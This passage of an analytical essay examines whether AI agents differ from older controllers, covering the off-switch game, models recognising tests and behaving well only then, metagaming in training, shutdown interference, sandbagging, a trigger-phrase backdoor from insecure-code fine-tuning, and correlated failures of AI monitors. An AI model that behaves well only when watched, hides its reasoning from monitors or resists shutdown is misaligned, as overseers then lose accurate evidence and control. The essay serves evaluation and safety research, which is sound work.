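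Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, which can never be lower because waiting keeps the good cases and replaces the bad ones with 0. If the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, and it treats being switched off as information about what the human wants.

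The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by acting when e is above 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it bypasses a human who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. In this example the robot leaves the decision to the human only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. As the robot becomes more confident, justifiably or not, it has less reason to wait.

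The game is a counterexample to the claim that every planner must resist shutdown, because its agent plans with a model that includes the switch and still leaves the switch alone. It is less convincing as a design for current AI systems, because it assumes that the agent's objective is to do what the human wants, and training may not produce that objective. An agent that has learned some other objective, and is certain of it, can't learn anything more about that objective from the person at the switch.

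In some experiments, language models working as agents have interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. Critics objected that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

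## Systems that model the people overseeing them

Unclear instructions are one weakness of experiments on whether models resist shutdown. Another is that a model may be able to tell it is in an experiment. Training text includes many accounts of how people test AI systems, so a model can hold information about its overseers, just as it can about anything else in its surroundings.

Learned objectives and planning affect how a system behaves. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, also affects what people can infer from the system's safety record, because a record of good behaviour may mostly show how the system behaves when someone is checking.

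### Testing as a feedback loop

A developer who tests a model before release acts as a feedback controller. The model is the plant, the tests are the sensor, and the setpoint is the amount of misbehaviour the developer will accept. If the tests show more than that, the developer trains the model further or delays the release, then tests again.

Measurement disturbs ordinary plants too. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, but an engineer can correct for this because the tea cools by the same amount whatever reading the engineer hopes for. The loop fails when measuring the plant pushes the reading towards the setpoint. If the sensor in the heated room had hung above a radiator, the accumulating term would still have brought the measured error to zero while the rest of the room stayed cold.

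The effect on testing is easy to calculate. Suppose that a system misbehaves in a share b of real uses and recognises a share t of tests. It behaves well in every test that it recognises, and treats the others like real use. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is then

b(1 − t).

A system that misbehaves in 5 per cent of real uses, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests.

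By the rule of three, 300 clean tests put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the rate in tests. If the system recognises no tests, the same bound applies to b, the rate in real use. If it recognises a share t of them, the bound on b is 1 per cent divided by 1 − t, which is 5 per cent when t is 0.8 and 20 per cent when t is 0.95. When t is 0.99 the bound is 100 per cent, so the tests rule out no value of b. Testers who knew that t was 0.8 would need 1,500 clean tests to restore the 1 per cent bound, but they rarely know t, and the number of tests they need grows without limit as t approaches 1.

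The expression b(1 − t) is zero when b is 0 or t is 1. A developer who trains a model until it passes every test may have removed the misbehaviour or taught the model to recognise the tests, and the test results are the same in both cases.

A system may also mistake real use for a test, and behave well then too. If it misbehaves in a share b of real uses, recognizes a share t of tests, and mistakes a share f of real uses for tests, the rate of misbehavior in tests is b(1 − t)/(1 − f). When t and f are equal, this is b, and the tests are accurate again. Suspecting a test therefore distorts the measurement only if the system does so more often in one setting than in the other.

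### A gunnery predictor and an engine

During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it was meant to extrapolate from tracking data and forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The pilot was trying to evade the shell, so the machine had to model a person who wanted to defeat it. The project was not a success. The pilot was also the predictor's target rather than its overseer. He couldn't correct it or switch it off, and it held no information about the engineers who could.

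Some machines measure their overseers. Many new cars have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and an alarm that sounds if the driver looks away from the road for too long. But the car's designers chose what the camera measures, much as refinery engineers choose what their controllers measure, and the camera gives the car no information about the people who test it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. Their engine software recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers who measured the exhaust on open roads found far more nitrogen oxides than they expected from the laboratory results, and in 2015 the company admitted the deception.

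Machines that behave well only when tested are not new. Volkswagen's engine software and a language model can both distinguish tests from other inputs. Engineers programmed the software to do this, whereas a model may learn to do it without anyone intending it. In Adler's terms, this is hardly a difference in kind between the machines, but it changes who knows about the behaviour. People at Volkswagen knew, so investigators could question them and courts could punish them, which gives other engineers a reason not to do the same. When a model learns to recognise tests, the results may mislead even its own developers.

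Volkswagen's software recognised a standard procedure with fixed conditions, so testing a car on the road was enough to defeat it. An AI system that has learned to recognise tests may also recognise ones that nobody had designed when its training ended.

### How well models tell tests from use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether language models can tell when they are being tested, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They assembled 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

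Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one (counting a tie as half). Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Li and colleagues built an improved version with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For each of 12 models, they chose up to five questions from a list of 20, picking the combination that best brought out that model's ability on a sample. Most of the questions were directly about testing. One indirect question was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone in a concrete way. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

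The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 across three releases, and Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 across two.

The measurement has some biases. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the choice of which model's transcripts to include could change the rankings. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. They treat the result as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted.

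If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could flag about 67 per cent of tests while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of real uses, which would make t about 0.67 rather than 0.89. If the model behaved well whenever it flagged a case as a test, 300 clean tests would give a bound of 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With an AUROC of 0.76, the bound would be about 1.5 per cent. By this estimate, models of early 2026 would have weakened the evidence from tests but not made it worthless.

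In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues object to saying that such models "know" they are being tested. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out that sorting other conversations is different from recognising one's own situation. A network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors. This is a good objection to the title of Needham and colleagues' paper. To answer it, researchers need evidence of models raising the possibility of a test during their own tasks without being asked.

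### What models write unprompted

That evidence comes mainly from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how this reasoning changed while OpenAI trained its model o3, and reported their findings in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The study was part of a collaboration with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

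Researchers studied a stage of training that was meant to improve a model's abilities and came before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of misconduct tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for misconduct rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

They also found an increase in a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will score or monitor the work, whether or not it is a test. In one scenario, the model considered whether hidden checks would catch its workaround for a requirement. In others, it wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard". Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that working out what earns a reward may be useful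 in many kinds of training.

One of their scenarios, which put the model under pressure to falsify a log, shows the ambiguity in b(1 − t). Between the end of the ability training and the released version, which had also had safety training, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent and the rate of metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. The researchers said they could not yet tell which.

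Companies now publish figures on evaluation awareness in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

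Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also looks for signs of test awareness in a network's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema reported the company's result for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's treating the situation as a test to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains, reasonably, that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

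Internal readings pick up awareness of being tested that the chain of thought omits. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) summarises Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5 per cent of turns, the internal readings showed awareness but the model wrote nothing about it. In 0.8 per cent, the model wrote about being in a test but the readings showed no awareness, and in 0.3 per cent there were both. On these figures, anyone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness, and the internal readings missed nearly three quarters of the cases where the model openly mentioned it.

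OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Their only common result is that each company's newer models showed more awareness than its older ones.

Awareness affects the arithmetic only if a system's behaviour depends on it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) and *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) report experiments in which some models behaved differently when researchers told them about testing or monitoring. The size of the effect varied a great deal between models.

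Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models did worse on a safety test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This contradicts the assumption that a system behaves well in every test it recognises. A model may recognise a test but misjudge what it measures, or may take less care because nothing seems to be at stake. In such cases the tests overstate the danger in real use. But a system that takes less care in apparent tests becomes more dangerous if it mistakes real use for a test. In some of the incidents of 2026, models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

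### Chimpanzees and Clever Hans

Summerfield and colleagues have a broader complaint about research on scheming, by which they mean AI systems pursuing the wrong goals covertly and strategically. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Nobody had worked out how often apes would produce such pairs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

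Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on AI. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In other studies, researchers told models to underperform and then reported that they did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also object to the conflicting instructions in shutdown experiments, and point out that nobody would worry about a model that wavered between two desserts after equally conflicting instructions.

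They don't rule out scheming, but they want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition, and state in advance what would count as evidence. Some later work does part of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, for example, compared versions of the same model across its training. But a program still has to classify which passages of a chain of thought count as awareness, and this can involve the same kind of over-reading that misled Washoe's trainers.

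Their criticism applies much more to claims about what models want than to the arithmetic of testing. They mention Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do sums by stamping a hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him to stop. Hans didn't understand arithmetic or plan to deceive anyone, but his sensitivity to the tester was enough to make the test useless. In the same way, b(1 − t) requires only that good behaviour go together with signs of a test, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions.

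### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They still treat deception as an engineering problem because they think defenders have several advantages. Defenders can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add protections outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the usefulness of examining internals depends on how the system is built and how much people invest in the methods.

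The results from Anthropic support this in part. Internal readings found that models were aware of being tested when their answers did not reveal it. But the readings are hard to interpret. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested, or it might spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use.

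Inspection is another sensor in the loop. If developers train a model until its internal readings look clean, they may get a model whose awareness the readings don't detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give a similar warning about training against the chain of thought. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some sensors out of training and using them only to check the result.

Overseers can also make tests harder to recognise, and good evidence supports the engineering view on this point. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce that turn while another model simulated the software tools. A judge model then compared the simulated runs with the originals in pairs and correctly identified the real run 57.4 per cent of the time. This corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.57, far below the 0.76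 to 0.89 that Li and colleagues found, though the comparison is loose because the judges and tasks differed.

Astra still wrote about being in a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, or 0.063 per cent. If Astra recognised 9.6 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, the rate in the remaining runs would be 0.069 per cent. If it silently recognised 80 per cent and behaved well in those, the rate in the rest would be about 0.3 per cent. Neither figure includes misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged runs by their chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal misconduct there.

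### Whether early tests filter out bad systems

To illustrate how early, less critical work filters out bad systems, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

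This filter works extremely well for a system that misbehaves whether or not anyone is checking, but much less well for one that recognises tests. The table gives the chance that a system which misbehaves in 5 per cent of real uses will pass 300 tests without a failure.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of passing all 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 47% |
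| 0.99 | 86% |

Suppose that 1,000 systems all misbehave in 5 per cent of real uses, and that 900 of them recognise no tests while 100 recognise 99 per cent of them. After 300 tests each, the 900 will almost certainly have been removed, and about 86 of the others will remain. Testing has then removed more than nine tenths of the bad systems, but the remaining ones are those whose test results least reflect their behaviour in real use. Further testing would help, since only about 22 of the 100 would pass ten rounds of 300 tests, but it would never remove a system that recognised every test.

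Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the filter consists largely of real work with low stakes, and that being able to recognise a test doesn't help a system outside one. This is a strong reply, because a robot that steals from shops will do so on ordinary errands, and its owners will hear about it. Volkswagen's software was caught in the same way, when people measured emissions during real driving. OpenAI's decision to monitor all of Astra's tool use after release is valuable for the same reason. Monitoring real use measures b directly, provided that the monitor notices the misbehaviour and the system doesn't behave differently where it expects not to be monitored.

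Low-stakes work is still a poor guide to misbehaviour that only becomes possible or worthwhile when the stakes are higher. The planner in the shutdown example would have passed any number of short trials without recognising them as trials. An agent without access to the company's payments can't misuse them, so a clean record from before it had access doesn't show what it would do once it did.

Monitoring the system after it gets that access would reveal the problem, but only once the system had begun to misbehave. People can manage many AI systems by correcting each fault after it appears, as they do with boilers and aircraft. This doesn't work when a fault does irreversible harm the first time it appears. In those cases, people need to know how the system will behave before they give it access, which is harder to find out if the system recognises tests.

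## Generality, and the features in combination

An AI agent is more general than a thermostat because it can take on a new job without being rebuilt. A firm can move an agent from sorting its email to paying its bills by changing the agent's permissions. To do a new job, a thermostat would need a new sensor, actuator and rule, and would then be a different machine.

### Generality, learning and autonomy

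Zhu defines the aim of building a generalist agent as a single maximisation. Let e be an environment, such as a particular kitchen or office, let g be a task, and let r_g be the reward that measures progress on it. The designer looks for the one policy π that achieves

max over π of E_{e,g}[Σ r_g(s_t, a_t)],

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and the average runs over environments and tasks. For the heated room, e and g never change, so there is nothing to average over.

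An average doesn't show how a system's scores are spread across tasks. A policy that scores 100 on half its tasks and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 50 on everything. For questions of risk, it is more useful to ask which tasks a system does well enough to matter. Even then, there is no natural way to count tasks, so one system is clearly more general than another only when it can do everything the other can and more.

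Generality in this sense is a property of the finished machine rather than the method used to build it. Nearly every regulatory loop in a refinery uses the PID algorithm, but each controller regulates one loop, with gains that someone chose for that loop. The "ladder of generality" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay ranks methods by how much effort they save programmers, so a method can rank high and still produce narrow machines.

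Autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person, is separate from generality. A thermostat is highly autonomous and very narrow, while a language model that drafts letters for someone who checks every line is general and has almost no autonomy. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI in aviation into four levels by the human role, from analysing information with no link to any decision (level 0) to operating with little or no human intervention in real time (level 3). A system's level doesn't depend on how many different things it can do.

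### A learned controller for a fusion reactor

Learning and generality can also occur separately, and a fusion experiment on a tokamak in Switzerland is a clear example. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold a very hot plasma away from the walls. Engineers usually control the magnets with a set of PID controllers and a program that estimates the plasma's shape in real time. They have to redo much of the design whenever physicists want a new shape.

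In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced all of this with one neural network. A designer first writes a reward that measures how close the plasma is to the desired current, position and outline. A training program then tries actions in a simulator, typically with 5,000 copies running for one to three days, and adjusts the network to increase the reward. Engineers then fix the network's parameters and connect it to the real machine. The network has 266,280 parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

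The network worked without further tuning. The team produced several shapes that physicists want to study, and in one experiment they held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. The network also found solutions that nobody had specified. When the reward depended only on the plasma's position and current, the network made the plasma less elongated, which removes a vertical instability and makes the plasma easier to control. Like the purely proportional heater, it settled slightly off target for some quantities, and the team suggested adding memory to remove the error.

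This system learned its policy, and the policy is not guaranteed to serve exactly the end its designers wrote down. To guard against a mismatch, Degrave and colleagues varied the simulated plasma's properties, penalised regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, and ended a simulated run with a large penalty if it broke an operating limit. But few people would call the controller a new kind of risk. In *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, a 2022 note in Nature Reviews Physics, Georgescu described it as another tool for physicists and observed that traditional methods could produce the same plasma shapes with more work.

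The network is reassuring because its connections are limited. A conventional controller forms the plasma and hands control to the network at a preset moment, after which the network sets 19 voltages for about a second. If its learned objective were completely wrong, it could spoil the experiment and perhaps damage the reactor. Its training gave it no information about anything outside the vessel, and it has no outputs that act on anything beyond the reactor.

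Degrave and colleagues claim "unprecedented flexibility and generality" for their method rather than for any single network. They trained a new network for each new kind of plasma, with a slightly different reward.

### How narrowness kept automation safe

Aviation has relied on the narrowness of its controllers more systematically than any other industry. Engineers approve an autopilot for a stated range of speeds, heights and weights, called its operating domain. Because an autopilot has few functions, they can work out what would happen if each one failed. They sort the failures into five classes, from catastrophic to no safety effect, and the class sets a design assurance level from A, the strictest, to E.

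Engineers then connect every requirement to the code. If an aircraft must sound a warning when it strays 300 feet from its assigned altitude, an engineer can point to the lines that compare its actual and assigned altitudes, and to the tests that run those lines. An inspector can also trace each line back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement is suspect, because it may do something nobody wanted.

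Learning breaks this last connection. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a designer can't derive a network's thousands of weights from the aircraft's requirements, or show by inspecting the weights that they meet those requirements. Engineers may also be unable to identify the network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to analyse how the network might fail.

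Test coverage becomes worthless as a check on a neural network. Engineers usually measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, because a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage.

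A narrow domain makes up for some of this. A function with five inputs, each divided into ten ranges, has 100,000 possible combinations, and a computer can test them all. A language model's input might be a page of 500 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows more than 10²³⁰⁰ combinations. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test or even list.

### What aviation regulators accept

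The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, whose parameters keep changing. Engineers can test a learned system before use and retest each new version. They can't do this for a system that changes in flight, and the FAA treats such systems as a matter for research. Under this division, the tokamak network is learned, and the X-15's adaptive controller, whose gains change, is closer to learning. The division doesn't capture language-model agents very well, because an agent with fixed parameters counts as learned even though its behaviour changes with every document it reads.

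The FAA proceeds case by case, starting with low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one trial, in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. A pilot always decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function needed only level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations.

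EASA began with general guidance, which asks for "learning assurance". This is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. The tokamak network would not have met the first condition, because its designers trained it with rewards, not labelled examples.

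Regulators have since widened the scope of their work, but much of it remains in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance covering training by reward and operations with no person present, and took comments until August. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected a joint American and European standard, limited to levels C and D, by the middle of 2026. The responsible committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

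The method has gaps even for narrow systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists defining the operating domain under EASA's framework and tracing it through to the network as a key remaining challenge. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance, a partial remedy in which a simple, conventionally verified program monitors the learned one and takes over if it leaves safe limits. This helps only if engineers can write the limits down, as they can for an aircraft's speed and angle of climb.

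So regulators have not rejected learning. They accept that they can't trace a requirement into a neural network, and so rely more on a bounded domain and a short list of hazards. Both are harder to establish for a general agent. EASA suggests that authorities ask any applicant where the boundaries of the system's domain lie and what the system should not be used for. The developer of a general agent can answer the second question with a list of forbidden uses, but the agent or its monitors then have to recognise those uses, whereas an autopilot isn't connected to systems outside its task.

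Defenders of the continuum view can answer that a general model can be given a narrow job. An airline could use a language model only to summarise maintenance reports, give it no tools and have a mechanic read every summary. Engineers could then list the hazards of the application without listing everything the model can do. I think this is right, and it is how a cautious firm would use such a model. But restricting the model this way gives up the wide access that makes an agent valuable in large part.

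### How general current systems are

Broad competence might still be an illusion if models only repeat what they saw in training. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to rule this out. It puts a system into small game-like environments with no instructions. The system has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all the environments. The score depends on how efficiently the system acts compared with people, so a system can achieve something and still score low.

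At the release, the foundation's best score for a frontier model was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a revision of its paper that April. It reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. All three scores are for tasks that the foundation keeps from general release. Anyone who concluded in March that models lacked this ability altogether would have mistaken a very low degree of it for a difference in kind.

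A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. Astra's September score of 62.7 per cent came from the harness that the foundation uses for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, though the higher one may be the better guide to what a company can get out of its own model. The gap between them shows how much of an agent's competence depends on the fairly simple program around the network.

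Both scores warrant caution because developers knew the format by then and could train on similar games, and because the environments are small, closed worlds where a mistake wastes a few moves. Performance on open-ended work is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Large language models are also far too slow for the tokamak, where the controller has 50 millionths of a second to produce each set of voltages. A language-model agent has a far broader range than the tokamak network, but that range doesn't include the network's, so the agent is not more general by the stricter comparison above.

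Uneven ability is reassuring in one way, because a long plan can fail at its weakest step, but it also makes failures harder to predict. If a person solves a hard equation, an examiner can assume they can add. A model's success on a hard task is much weaker evidence that it will succeed at an easier one.

### When a narrow fault spreads

The same parameters serve all of a language model's tasks, so changing them to suit one task may alter the others. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained an undisclosed security hole.

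The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they had selected were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was considerably lower on a longer list of questions that the researchers had registered in advance, so the 20 per cent partly reflects the choice of questions.

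The controls are the most informative part of the study. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another model learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That model didn't become misaligned either. The insecure code was identical in both sets of examples, but the replies betrayed the user only in the original set. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its misaligned answers to other questions were largely confined to prompts with that phrase, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have seen little wrong.

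The journal version appeared in Nature in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. More capable models were not safer in this respect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at why the damage spreads unevenly. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow fault equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. Fine-tuning changed the network's internal activity on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, and these changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree, which fits the idea that one internal change produces both behaviours. The activity on a question before fine-tuning could also help predict how misaligned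 the answer would be afterwards, which might eventually help testers decide where to look.

By comparison, an autopilot whose altimeter reads 200 feet too high will fly 200 feet too low all day, and may crash. But the error doesn't affect how well the autopilot holds its heading or the accuracy of the fuel gauge, so an investigator who finds the bad altimeter has found the whole fault.

The contrast isn't perfect, because faults in older machines sometimes spread from one system to another too, as the electrical fault on the X-15 did. But such faults spread through wiring, and an engineer with a circuit diagram can see which systems share a power supply and separate them. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a neural network that would show how writing insecure code is connected to expressing contempt for people.

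The finding is limited as evidence about real use, because Betley and colleagues trained the fault in deliberately, and a developer who tests a fine-tuned model on ordinary questions would have a good chance of noticing it. The damage can also be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored aligned behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Good training seems to spread across tasks much as bad training does, and developers rely on this whenever they release a model into situations it wasn't trained on. Still, a developer who changes one skill of a general model has to retest the others, whereas an engineer who recalibrates an altimeter doesn't have to retest the cabin lights.

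### One model in many roles

Generality also allows a hospital, a bank and a software company to use the same model at once. If each used its own system, their failures would be roughly independent, and the others would carry on while one was down. But a fault in a shared model can affect all three on the same day.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the cost of sharing. Suppose that a machine has two channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and that it is safe as long as one of them works. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of all failures have a cause that strikes both channels together. Then both fail about

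0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

of the time, which is a hundred times as often. Making each channel somewhat better hardly helps if the shared tenth remains.

Correlated failure has many precedents in older machines, and we can learn about it from the history of automation. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried a backup for the unit that measured its motion. Both units ran the same software and failed when a number was too large for it to handle, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in airlines, hospitals and banks.

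Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of simultaneous failure less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written separately from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Language models' errors are also correlated. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

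This affects the layered defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which include using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, or a model trained on much the same text, it may miss exactly the errors that the agent makes. An independent check, such as a fixed spending limit at the bank, is cruder but doesn't share the model's faults.

### Carlsmith's combination

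Each feature that people cite as a reason to discount the record of older controllers has appeared in some machine that worries people little, or only in familiar ways.

| System | Learned its behaviour | Plans while running | Distinguishes tests or overseers | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery planner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Volkswagen engine software | No | No | One official test | No |
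| Tokamak network | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language-model agent (2026) | Yes | To some extent | To some extent | Broad but uneven |

AlphaZero is the most instructive case in the table. It learned to judge positions and it plans by searching ahead, so it has the two features cited most often in arguments about dangerous optimisers, but it only plays board games. This suggests that no single feature matters much and that any danger comes from having them together.

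The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith develops this idea carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers systems that meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power when done very well, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

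The conditions support one another. A planner without strategic awareness never considers gaining power, because its model contains no such option. A system with strategic awareness but no plans of its own could accurately describe a coup in an essay without attempting one. A planner that understands power but isn't good at anything important would fail if it tried to gain power.

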